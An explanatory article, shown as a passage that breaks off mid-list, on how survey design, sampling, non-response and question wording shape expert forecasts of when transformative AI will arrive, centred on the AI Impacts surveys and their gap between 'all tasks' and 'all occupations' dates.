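# How the Method of Asking Shapes Expert Forecasts of When Transformative AI Will Arrive

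## What a forecast of AI's arrival is, and the ways of getting one

Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Forecasts of when it will arrive depend heavily on the judgement of people who know the field, which researchers usually gather by asking them. In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports two dates for what looks like one event. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50% chance that by 2116 machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

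The forecast date for occupations is 69 years later than the date for tasks. Since an occupation presumably consists of tasks, the two dates should be close, or the one for occupations should be earlier. The survey assigned its questions at random, so the gap probably comes from the questions themselves rather than from differences between the people who answered them.

Elicitation is the procedure that turns people's beliefs into stated probabilities or dates. Anyone who runs an elicitation, or acts on a date from one, needs to know how much of that date reflects the respondents' beliefs about AI and how much reflects the procedure.

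### The parts of a date forecast

Each study defines the event it asks people to forecast, and the definition can affect the answer. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences when machines would be able to do 90% of the tasks that humans are paid to do, and when they would be able to do 99%. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching the first level within 25 years and the second within 50.

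A cumulative distribution is a curve that gives, for each year, the probability that the event has happened by then. The curve can rise or stay flat but never fall, since an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. In the 2023 survey, 196 respondents gave probabilities that fell over time, and the researchers discarded those answers. The curve doesn't have to reach 100%, because a forecaster may think the event will never happen. The median year is the year at which the curve crosses 50%, and the spread is how widely the probability is distributed around that year.

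News reports usually carry only the median year, and a lot goes missing that way. Take two invented forecasters:

| Chance that the event has happened by | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 25% |
| 2035 | 12% | 36% |
| 2045 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 90% | 60% |
| 2100 | 99% | 75% |

Forecasts A and B both have a median year of 2045, but the middle half of A's probability falls between about 2038 and 2054, while the middle half of B's falls between 2030 and 2100, with another quarter on later or never. For a government deciding whether to have a retraining programme ready by 2030, the chance that transformative AI arrives by then is 2% under A and 25% under B.

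The same thing happens with the real survey. Its respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037. The answers to the two questions are therefore ten years apart at the 10% point, compared with 69 years at the median. Somebody planning for an early arrival faces a much smaller contradiction than the headline dates suggest.

A condition can also drop out on the way to the headline. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a repeated survey of experts, proven forecasters and the public. In spring 2026 it asked whether most of its own panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists, roughly a system that outdoes strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave this an 80%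 chance and, *if* it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives 20%, 40% and 60%. The year with an even chance overall is then about 2057, not 2050. (This is rough, since it treats the medians of separate answers as if one person had given them all.)

"Spread" can mean how unsure each person is or how far people differ. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, worked out a "50%-year", or median year, for each expert. For reliable weather forecasts, the middle expert's year was 1975, a quarter of the experts had years before 1972, and a quarter had years after 1988. Those figures show only disagreement, since an expert whose year was 1975 might have been nearly certain of it or have had hardly any idea. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, could separate the two in LEAP's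 first three waves. They found that individual uncertainty made up 49% of the total variation and disagreement 51%, so a published result that shows only one of them leaves out about half of the variation.

Finally, forecasters give only a few points on a curve, and researchers fill in the rest. The 2023 survey collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each person, and the researchers fitted a gamma distribution (a standard lopsided curve) to them before averaging across people. Half the respondents were given the years and asked for the probabilities. For occupations, the latest of those years was 2073, 50 years ahead. These respondents gave no probabilities for later years, so whatever their curves contribute to the date of 2116 comes from the fitted shape.

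### Framing and anchoring

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a question's wording or format when the thing asked about stays the same. To detect one, the organiser has to split the respondents at random, give each group a different version and compare the answers, as Grace and colleagues did with their questions about dates. But if "occupation" makes people think of plumbing and "task" doesn't, then 2047 and 2116 are answers to different questions, and the gap between them is at least partly due to a difference in what was asked about.

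Anchoring occurs when a number or date that respondents have just seen pulls their answers toward it. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme case in which Ezra Karger and others asked college graduates how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. The answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was presented. The very low ones came from people who had first seen example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be less easily swayed, but that is a guess.

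Background information can also anchor forecasts. LEAP told its panelists that generative AI assisted with about 2% of US work hours, and the median expert forecast 18% for 2030. A later version of the study behind the 2% figure estimated the share at 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panelists who had seen 4.1% might well have forecast more than 18%, but testing this would require a comparison group.

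### Five ways of asking

A questionnaire goes to many people, and each answers alone. Because each extra respondent costs little, it can reach thousands, and the organisers can test different wordings on random subgroups. Respondents spend limited time on it, and nobody is there to notice if they misread a question. The 2023 survey offered participants $50 regardless of their answers. Its organisers concede that AI researchers are not known to be good at forecasting, but argue that they are still worth asking because they know the technology and have watched how fast it advances.

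In a structured interview, an interviewer puts the same questions in the same order to one expert at a time. The interviewer can notice misreadings as they happen, ask for the reasoning behind a date, and return to an answer that contradicts an earlier one. Each interview takes hours of skilled work, so samples stay small, and the interviewer's reactions can influence the expert's answers. Interviews can also help prepare a larger survey. AI Impacts tested its new survey questions in interviews with researchers and students before sending them out.

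The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi exercise in the early 1950s to get a group's opinion without a meeting. In the usual procedure, chosen experts answer anonymously, see how their answers compare with the rest of the panel's, and may then revise them and explain why (Khodyakov, 2023). This repeats until they agree or the planned rounds run out. Anonymity keeps a loud or famous panelist from dominating, but panelists often want to know who gave an answer in order to make sense of it. Gordon and Helmer's study ran this way, with 82 experts and four questionnaires about two months apart. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports a series of RAND experiments in which opinions usually converged, mostly between the first round and the second.

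A superforecaster panel is made up of people chosen for their forecasting record instead of their field. Superforecasters were highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions, and most of them finished in the top 2% of a tournament run for the US intelligence services. LEAP has 60 superforecasters and 339 experts. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys and the median expert spent 44 (probably an undercount, since the clock stopped whenever somebody left the page to look something up). Panels like this usually pay for accuracy and ask for written reasons. Their members' record doesn't show whether skill at forecasting geopolitics carries over to a technology several decades out.

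A prediction market is open to anyone with money to trade, rather than to a chosen panel. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if the event happens by a given date and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 30 cents, someone who thinks the chance is 40% expects to gain by buying, and the buying pushes the price up. The price therefore works as a running group forecast. Open forecasting platforms also let anyone take part, but they typically collect probabilities directly and award points.

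| Method | Who answers | Time spent | Do they see others' views? | Pay for accuracy? | Does anyone score them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Hundreds or thousands of invited experts | Usually one sitting | No | Rarely; a flat fee or nothing | Rarely |
| Structured interview | A few chosen experts | Often an hour or more each | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Delphi exercise | A chosen panel, often a few dozen | Several rounds over weeks or months | Yes, anonymously, between rounds | Rarely | Rarely |
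| Superforecaster panel | People with a measured record | 90 minutes per survey in LEAP; months in some tournaments | Depends on the design | Usually | Yes, once questions resolve |
| Prediction market | Anyone who can trade | As long as they like | Yes, through the price | Yes, through trading profit | Yes, through gains and losses |

Real exercises combine these methods. LEAP is a questionnaire that also includes superforecasters and offers prizes for accuracy. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 took 169 experts and superforecasters through four stages over four months. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes rewards for accuracy and for reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

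The methods also give different dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), places the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s and that of the researchers' survey in 2047. The markets and the survey asked different people about different events at different times, so the method alone doesn't account for the whole difference.

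### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts, because a single event either happens or doesn't.

The Brier score for a single forecast is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all the questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible score, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25.

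Suppose ten questions ask whether AI systems will pass certain test scores by the end of the year, and the answer to five of them turns out to be yes. One forecaster says 50% to every question. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and score 0.25, but they are useless because they don't separate likely outcomes from unlikely ones. A second forecaster says 80% to five questions, four of which turn out to be yes, and 20% to the other five, one of which turns out to be yes. Eight of these forecasts score 0.04 and two score 0.64, for an average of 0.16. They are also perfectly calibrated, and they show which outcomes are more likely. A third forecaster sorts the questions the same way but says 100% and 0%. Eight of these forecasts score 0 and two score 1, for an average of 0.20, which is worse than the second forecaster's average only because of overconfidence.

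Under this rule, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 30% and reports *r* has an expected score of 0.3(1 − *r*)² + 0.7*r*², which simplifies to (*r* − 0.3)² + 0.21. That is smallest when *r* is 0.3. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules, and Witkowski (2021) traces them to meteorologists of the 1950s, who wanted to encourage truthful forecasts and to compare forecasters. LEAP bases its accuracy prizes on rules of this kind.

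A forecast of "50% by 2047" gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event has happened by then. The most quoted probability is therefore the only one that gets the same score either way. Other points on the curve are better tests. The survey's "10% by 2027" will score 0.01 if machines can't do every task by then and 0.81 if they can, but a single result is very little evidence of calibration.

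All of this requires a known outcome, and forecasts for 2047 don't have one yet. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Organisers can also ask about nearer events. In spring 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast the time horizon that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would measure by the end of the year. The time horizon is the length of software task, in human working time, that the best AI system completes 80% of the time. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, and before the survey closed METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Such quick feedback can show who is forecasting the current trend well, but not who is right about 2050, because that depends on whether the trend lasts.

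Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether forecasters who are accurate on near-term questions tend to hold particular views about distant ones. The XPT had the same aim, and 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known outcomes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on those 38, so near-term scores have so far given little reason to prefer either group's long-range dates.

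Some long-range questions can resolve before their deadlines, but only if the event happens. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. These forecasts can be scored as soon as AI does this, but otherwise not until 2040. Grading forecasters on all the questions resolved so far therefore includes too many cases of fast progress and makes the boldest forecasts look better than they are. A fairer test uses only questions whose deadlines have passed.

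## Large surveys of AI researchers: who is asked and who replies

The 2047 and 2116 dates come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts uses "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for the milestone covering all tasks and "full automation of labor" (FAOL) for the one covering all occupations.

A survey of AI researchers invites some of the people who chose to work on AI, and a fraction of them reply. Each step can skew the opinions in the sample. People who expect a lot from AI may be more likely to make a career of it, a mailing list can favour one part of the field, and people with strong views may be more or less likely to reply. Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who don't. An organiser can reduce it by getting more people to reply, but more replies won't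 correct for an unrepresentative mailing list or a field that attracts optimists.

### How AI Impacts runs the survey

AI Impacts builds its mailing list from publication records instead of deciding person by person who counts as an expert. For the 2023 survey, the organisers looked for the contact details of everyone who had published at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. (Most machine learning research appears at conferences.) They found around 20,000 people and wrote to each one individually, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method. Outsiders can check this rule, and people can't join the survey through a link forwarded by a like-minded friend.

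The researchers first receive a notice that a survey is coming, then the invitation, then a series of reminders. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Reminders matter a great deal. In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, tried sending invitations under different logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and no organisation at all. The combinations of logos all got 8–9% of people to reply, whereas several reminders usually bring the figure to about 17%. Reminders therefore roughly double the response, and the choice of logo seems to do very little. (Grace says this wasn't a careful experiment, since she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.)

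AI Impacts also pays respondents, and has tried different amounts over the years to see what gets more people to answer. At $50 each, a couple of thousand respondents cost about $100,000.

In test interviews before the survey, people talk through their answers aloud, explaining what they think each question means and how they reach their answers. This can reveal misreadings that the organisers would never find in the finished data, where a date from somebody who misunderstood the question looks like any other date.

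Software then assigns each respondent a random path through the questions. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of respondents, so AI Impacts can ask far more questions than one person would tolerate and compare different versions of the same question. Some things stay fixed for each respondent. For example, a person who starts with questions that name a year and ask for a probability gets that format throughout, because switching would be confusing.

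Because respondents are randomly assigned to different questions, fewer people contribute to any one date than take the survey. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists 1,714 answers to the HLMI question, out of 2,778 respondents. In a random sample of 1,714 people, chance alone would rarely move an average probability near 50% by more than 2.4 percentage points. The combined forecast for HLMI climbs from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or two points a year on average, so 2.4 points corresponds to a little over a year. Tripling the sample would therefore make the date only slightly more precise.

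Because respondents took random paths through the survey, only a quarter of them answered one particular question about human extinction. The others got a slightly different version, but some readers concluded that they had skipped the question. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it, and 90% answered even the most-skipped question, about when machines could do the job of an AI researcher. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the last page.

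### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts has kept the wording almost identical since 2016, so the editions can show whether opinion has changed.

| Edition | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Median year, HLMI | Median year, FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | about 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved for six years, as thezvi noted in *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post on the 2023 results. It then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year. The timing suggests that ChatGPT was a reason. The 2022 survey ran from June to August, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. By the October 2023 survey, every respondent had had most of a year to try it or something like it.

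AI Impacts also changed its mailing list between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. In 2016 and 2022 it invited only NeurIPS and ICML authors. Two of the venues it added in 2023, AAAI and IJCAI, cover a wider range of AI topics, and their authors might have given different dates in 2022 too. Comparing only NeurIPS and ICML authors in both years would avoid this problem. Grace points out that answers about existential risk stayed much the same after the list grew. This suggests that the larger list had little effect on those answers, but it is weak evidence about the effect on dates.

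The FAOL date has swung much more, about 28 years later and then 48 years earlier, mostly because it is read off a flat curve. The 2023 forecast for FAOL rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, about half a percentage point a year, which is a quarter of the slope for HLMI. The same change in probability therefore moves the FAOL date about four times as far. The 48-year shift in the FAOL date between 2022 and 2023 was nearly four times the 13-year shift in the HLMI date, so researchers may have revised their views of the two milestones by similar amounts.

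The fourth edition went out in December 2024, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). AI Impacts published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 who answered a year earlier. Grace mentions that tens of thousands of people didn't answer in 2024. If that means 20,000 or more, the response rate was at most about 7%, or half that of 2023, and any comparison between the two editions has to allow for a different mix of respondents.

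The opinions in the 2024 results were nearly two years old by the time anyone could read them, and the field had changed a lot in the meantime. Because of this delay, the results are useful for scoring researchers' predictions but much less useful for learning what researchers think now.

### What a 15% response rate can hide

In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts wrote to gave no answer. Whether this matters depends on how different they are. For an average, the error is

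(share who didn't reply) × (average among those who replied − average among those who didn't).

Suppose the 15% who replied gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, and the 85% who didn't would have given it 40%. The error is 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 points, so the true average is 41.5%. If that average rises two points a year, it should reach 50% about four years later, around 2051. If the two groups held the same views, the error would be zero, even at a response rate of 2%.

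The response rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a survey's quality. Raising it from 4% to 15% shrinks the multiplier only from 0.96 to 0.85. A higher rate helps mainly if it brings in people who are less keen on the subject, which narrows the difference in opinion between those who answer and those who don't.

A 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Grace cites Hamilton's (2003) analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26%. Rates were lower for longer mailing lists, and a survey sent to more than 20,000 people could expect about 10%. This rebuts the criticism that AI Impacts did an unusually bad job of getting replies, but it doesn't show whether the 85% who didn't reply would have given different dates, since other surveys of this size could be biased too.

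#### Checking who is missing

AI Impacts looked up public details about a large number of people who hadn't replied in 2023 and compared them with those who had. Most groups replied at similar rates, but women replied at about 66% of the overall rate, meaning that roughly 10% of the women invited replied. People who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia also replied less often, at 84% of the overall rate, or between 12% and 13%. Those who replied expected HLMI earlier than other respondents.

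Women were about 10% of the people invited but about 6.6% of those who replied. Suppose, for illustration, that women gave HLMI a 30% chance by 2047 and men gave it 51.4%, which combine to give the survey's 50%. Weighting women's answers at 10% would lower the average to 49.3% and make the date for a 50% chance about four months later.

Suppose that people who studied in Asia were 40% of those invited and so 33.6% of those who replied, and that they gave a 60% chance by 2047 while everyone else gave 45%. Weighting each group by its share of the invitations gives an average of 51% and makes the median year about six months earlier. This correction and the previous one nearly cancel. Even if the real differences in opinion were twice as large as these invented ones, neither correction would move the date by much more than a year.

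An organiser can make such corrections by weighting the answers. Each woman's answer would count 1/0.66, or about 1.5 times, and each answer from someone who studied in Asia about 1.2 times. But this works only for characteristics that the organiser can look up, and it assumes that the women who replied have similar views to the women who didn't, which the organiser can't check.

#### When people stay away because of their opinions

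A reader called lilly made the best-known objection in a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), an online summary of the results. Many AI researchers don't seem worried about the risks of AI, and they may not have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently from those who did. The same argument applies to forecasts of dates, since a researcher who thinks talk of human-level AI is silly has little reason to spend 15 minutes on the survey.

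To see how large such a group would need to be, suppose that its members would give HLMI a 10% chance by 2047 and that none of them replied. Suppose also that the other non-respondents think like the respondents, who gave it a 50% chance.

| Share of all invited researchers who stay away because of their views | Chance of HLMI by 2047 with them included | Median year moves later by about |
|---|---|---|
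| 8.5% | 46.6% | 2 years |
| 25% | 40% | 5 years |
| 42.5% | 33% | 8 or 9 years |

The smallest group in the table, 8.5% of the people invited, is based on a small poll. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link for explaining why. Only twelve did, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent harm they expected from such research, such as support for slowing AI down. Grace writes that this poll could point to about 10% of those who don't reply staying away because of their opinions, though she thinks that unlikely. Since 85% of the people invited didn't reply, that would be 8.5% of everyone invited. Twelve answers are far too few to rely on, and people who are fed up with a survey are also unlikely to click on its feedback link. But the table shows that a boycott of that size would move the HLMI date by only about two years, and that moving it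 by a decade would take close to half the field.

The calculation assumes that the probability rises by a steady two percentage points a year. The real curve probably flattens after its median, so the calculation likely underestimates the larger shifts. The FAOL forecast is also much more sensitive than the HLMI forecast. A group that lowers the average probability by ten points makes the HLMI date about five years later and the FAOL date about twenty years later.

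Some surveys report the median respondent's date instead of averaging everyone's curves, which makes the worst case simple to calculate. If a share *s* of the people invited didn't reply and all of them would have given dates later than the median, the true median lies at the 50/(1 − *s*) percentile of the answers received. With 10% missing, that is the 56th percentile, and with 30% missing it is the 71st. Once half are missing, the answers received put no limit on how late the true median could be. Arithmetic alone therefore can't show that the median is right in a survey with a 15% response rate, so the argument has to be about how much the people who didn't reply plausibly differ from those who did.

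#### Grace's replies

Grace defends the survey by distinguishing people who never start it from people who start but don't finish. The numbers support her on the second group.

Only about 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any. They see at most three pages before leaving, and only the third mentions extinction. Almost everyone who answers one question finishes the survey.

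Grace argues that people who never started the survey can't have stayed away because it covered extinction, since the invitation was too vague to tell them that it did. She also doubts that many people recognise her or her organisation, because the response rate didn't depend on the logo.

Her strongest evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said it had been a particular interest of theirs, which gives a rough upper limit on the share who work on AI safety. The median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster was 5% both for the whole sample and for those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", so enthusiasts can't have produced that figure.

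This defence is convincing about risk, but it applies only partly to dates. The invitation does not mention extinction, but it does give the topic as the future of AI, so a researcher who finds such forecasting pointless can still decline. A median risk of 5% is also hard to shift when many people answer exactly 5%, whereas the survey's dates come from averaged curves, which move whenever the mix of people changes. The ceiling of 10.3% is still useful. If those respondents gave HLMI a 70% chance by 2047, removing them all would lower the average for that year from 50% to 47.7%, which would make the 50% date about one year later.

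Grace concedes that some bias probably remains and suggests measuring it by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing how the answers change. If a randomly chosen group got $500 each and 40% replied, their forecast dates would show what the more reluctant researchers think. A cheaper check is to compare people who answered the first email with those who needed several reminders. If the late repliers give later dates, the people who never replied probably would too.

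### Who gets an invitation

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013 shows how much forecasts can depend on who is asked. They asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). Of 111 people at two conferences on artificial general intelligence, 72 replied, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2040. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and their median was 2050. The median was also 2050 among members of a Greek AI association, and it was 2048 among participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI.

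People who attend a conference on artificial general intelligence presumably tend to think it's achievable, so their earlier date is unsurprising. They were also the most likely to reply, and supplied 72 of the 170 answers. The median for all four groups together was 2040, the same as theirs. The combined date largely reflects the conference-goers' views, and a higher response rate among them would have given those views even more weight.

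The mailing list of a very large survey can be hard to judge. O'Donovan and others heard from more than 4,000 AI researchers, about 53% more than ESPAI did in 2023, but their response rate was 4%, which implies roughly 100,000 invitations. AI Impacts objects that the organisers chose the population themselves without making clear how, dropped about 20% of the completed surveys, and reported no effort to reduce or measure non-response bias. AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, is hardly a neutral judge of a rival survey, but these are the right things to check. The survey was also mainly about researchers' attitudes, so it isn't a substitute for ESPAI's forecasts of dates.

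The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 researchers in 2025. About three quarters of them (76%) thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This result is compatible with ESPAI's forecast of 2047, because a person can believe that current methods will fail and that somebody will find better ones within twenty years. Both surveys would need to include the same question to show whether one sample was more sceptical than the other.

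ESPAI's sampling rule has a similar gap, because it reaches people who publish, and frontier companies leave much of their work unpublished. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical that AI research done by AI would lead to explosive growth. The sample is too small to show how large the divide is, but the difference suggests that surveying people who publish may give later dates than surveying the staff of AI companies.

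### Who works in the field

Even a survey that everyone in AI answered would leave out people who considered the field and decided it had little promise. Sarma and colleagues warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, though some of that optimism may come from knowing the technology.

AI insiders and outsiders can have very different expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, October 2026) compares the views of American adults with those of staff at Anthropic, the AI company where the study was done. Of the adults, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030, compared with 91% of the staff. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

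Anthropic's staff see new models early and use them heavily, which could make them better informed. They also chose to work there, and many have a financial stake in the company's success. The comparison can't separate the effects of these factors. The questions about people's own work also aren't quite the same for both groups, since a programmer and a nurse are forecasting the automation of different jobs.

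Sacher and colleagues found that the two groups differed greatly in what they expected AI to be able to do. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. An organiser who wants to know why two samples disagree can likewise ask about capabilities and consequences separately.

Changes in the make-up of the field can also shift a survey's date, even if nobody changes their mind. In the 2016 edition of ESPAI, respondents who had studied in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. In the invented example from before, people who studied in Asia gave a 60% chance by 2047 and everyone else gave 45%. If the first group grew from 30% to 50% of the field, the average would rise by three percentage points and the median year would be about a year and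 a half earlier. An organiser can rule this out by holding the mix of respondents fixed when comparing editions, or by asking the same people again.

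## Defining the event: all tasks, all occupations and other thresholds

A survey can reach the right people and still produce dates that are hard to use, because the respondents may have different events in mind. ESPAI is the clearest case, since random assignment should have given its HLMI and FAOL groups much the same views about AI. Grace and colleagues give the wording that each group saw:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
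|---|---|---|
| What machines must do | "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | For any occupation, machines "could be built to carry out the task" at higher quality and lower cost |
| Human help allowed | None | None |
| What doesn't count | Anything where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury | The same |
| Possible or in use | "Think feasibility, not adoption" | The same |
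| Assumption about the world | Science continues "without major negative disruption" | None |
| Questions just before it in the same block | None about whole occupations | Dates for four named occupations, then for one of the last that machines will take over |
| Answers in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |

A nurse's job includes drawing blood, reading charts, calming frightened patients and deciding which of these to do next. Machines that can do every task can do all of these, including the deciding. The FAOL definition even uses the word "task" for a whole occupation. HLMI therefore seems to guarantee FAOL, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year.

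If anything, FAOL should come earlier. It requires only that somebody could build the machines, and it leaves out tasks that nobody does for a living. Cost could in principle make it come later, because a nurse who has read a chart once can use it for ten tasks, while ten separate machines might each have to read it again. But it's hard to see how that could take decades to fix.

### How large the gap is

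Respondents put FAOL far later than HLMI in all three editions with published dates.

| Edition | 10% chance: HLMI, FAOL | 50% chance: HLMI, FAOL | Gap at 50% | Wait for FAOL as a multiple of the wait for HLMI (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025, 2036 | 2061, about 2136 | about 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2029, 2050 | 2060, 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2027, 2037 | 2047, 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |

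The gap in years is smaller at 10% probability, where the 2023 respondents forecast a wait of 4 years for all tasks and 14 years for all occupations, but the wait for occupations is still 3.5 times as long.

The gap also appears in the raw answers, so it doesn't come from the curve-fitting either. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) summarises the 2023 answers as respondents typed them in. The median answer to how long it would be until there was a 50% chance of the event was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Other respondents gave the chance of each event within 20 years, and the medians were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

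The typical FAOL answers are also suspiciously round. In 2016 the median waits for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance were 50, 100 and 200 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2023 they were 40, 70 and 100 years. Respondents, especially in 2016, seem to have been saying "a very long time" rather than giving estimates.

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years estimated for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because AI can't do "all tasks" until the slowest area reaches human level, not just the median one.

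### What might explain it

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they and others have suggested several causes.

Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars, pandemics or a ban on AI research. When Adamczewski reran the original method, FAOL reached 20% in 2051, by which time HLMI had passed 50%. Suppose both groups agreed about everything else and a disruption would rule out FAOL by 2051. The chance of avoiding disruption would then be at most 0.20/0.50, or 40%, so researchers would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disruption large enough to stop automation within 28 years. If a disruption only slowed automation, they would have to think it even more likely. Few people are that pessimistic, so this assumption probably explains a small part of the gap at most.

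People may also have read "full automation of labor" as describing an economy in which machines have actually replaced everyone. Both groups saw the instruction to ignore adoption, but Grace and colleagues suspect from testing the questions that some people overlooked it. For this to explain the whole gap, respondents would have to expect employers to keep hiring people for about 70 years after machines become better and cheaper at everything. Some might expect that in a few protected professions, which would be enough to delay *full* automation.

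The testing also suggested that people may include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Other survey answers count against this as the main cause. When respondents wrote in an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, the most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts, media and sport (39). The forecasts for individual tasks follow the same pattern. Respondents expected machines to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, write a good machine learning paper in 19, prove publishable theorems in 22 and solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 27. AI researchers in 2023 seem to have thought that research would be harder to automate than manual work, though only a few of the survey's 39 tasks were physical.

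The word "occupation" may also suggest responsibility. A task usually comes with instructions and an end point, whereas somebody with a job has to work out what needs doing, keep at it for years and answer for the result. One comparison supports this. Respondents expected AI to be able to research and write a good paper in 19 years, but they put the job of AI researcher more than 27 years away, further than any of the 39 tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the task only required that a well-funded lab could get AI to do it, while the job required machines to do it better and more cheaply than people.

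Finally, the earlier questions may have changed how people thought about FAOL. Someone who has just dated the automation of surgeons, and then picked one of the hardest jobs to automate, has a difficult case in mind. Listing the parts of a whole can also lower the probability people give it. Suppose a person gives an 80% chance that machines will be able to do "all jobs" by 2060, then considers five occupations and gives each an 80% chance. The chance of automating all five is 0.8⁵, or 33%, if they are independent, and still 80% if they are perfectly correlated. The true figure is presumably in between, but the list draws attention to ways full automation could fail that the person hadn't considered.

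The HLMI group seems to have made the opposite mistake. Its combined forecast gave machines an even chance of being able to do *every* task within 24 years, but the forecast for solving a famous open problem in mathematics was 27 years, even though that is one of the tasks. Some respondents may have excluded this problem because most human workers can't solve it either, but those who read "every task" seem to have pictured fairly ordinary tasks.

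### An experiment to separate the explanations

An organiser could find out how much each cause contributes by varying the question one feature at a time. Everyone would give the chance that the event happens within 20 years. In 2023 the average answer was 35% for HLMI and 12% for FAOL, so there are about 22 points to explain. Software would then choose at random:

- the word "task" or "occupation";
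- whether the question includes the assumption about science;
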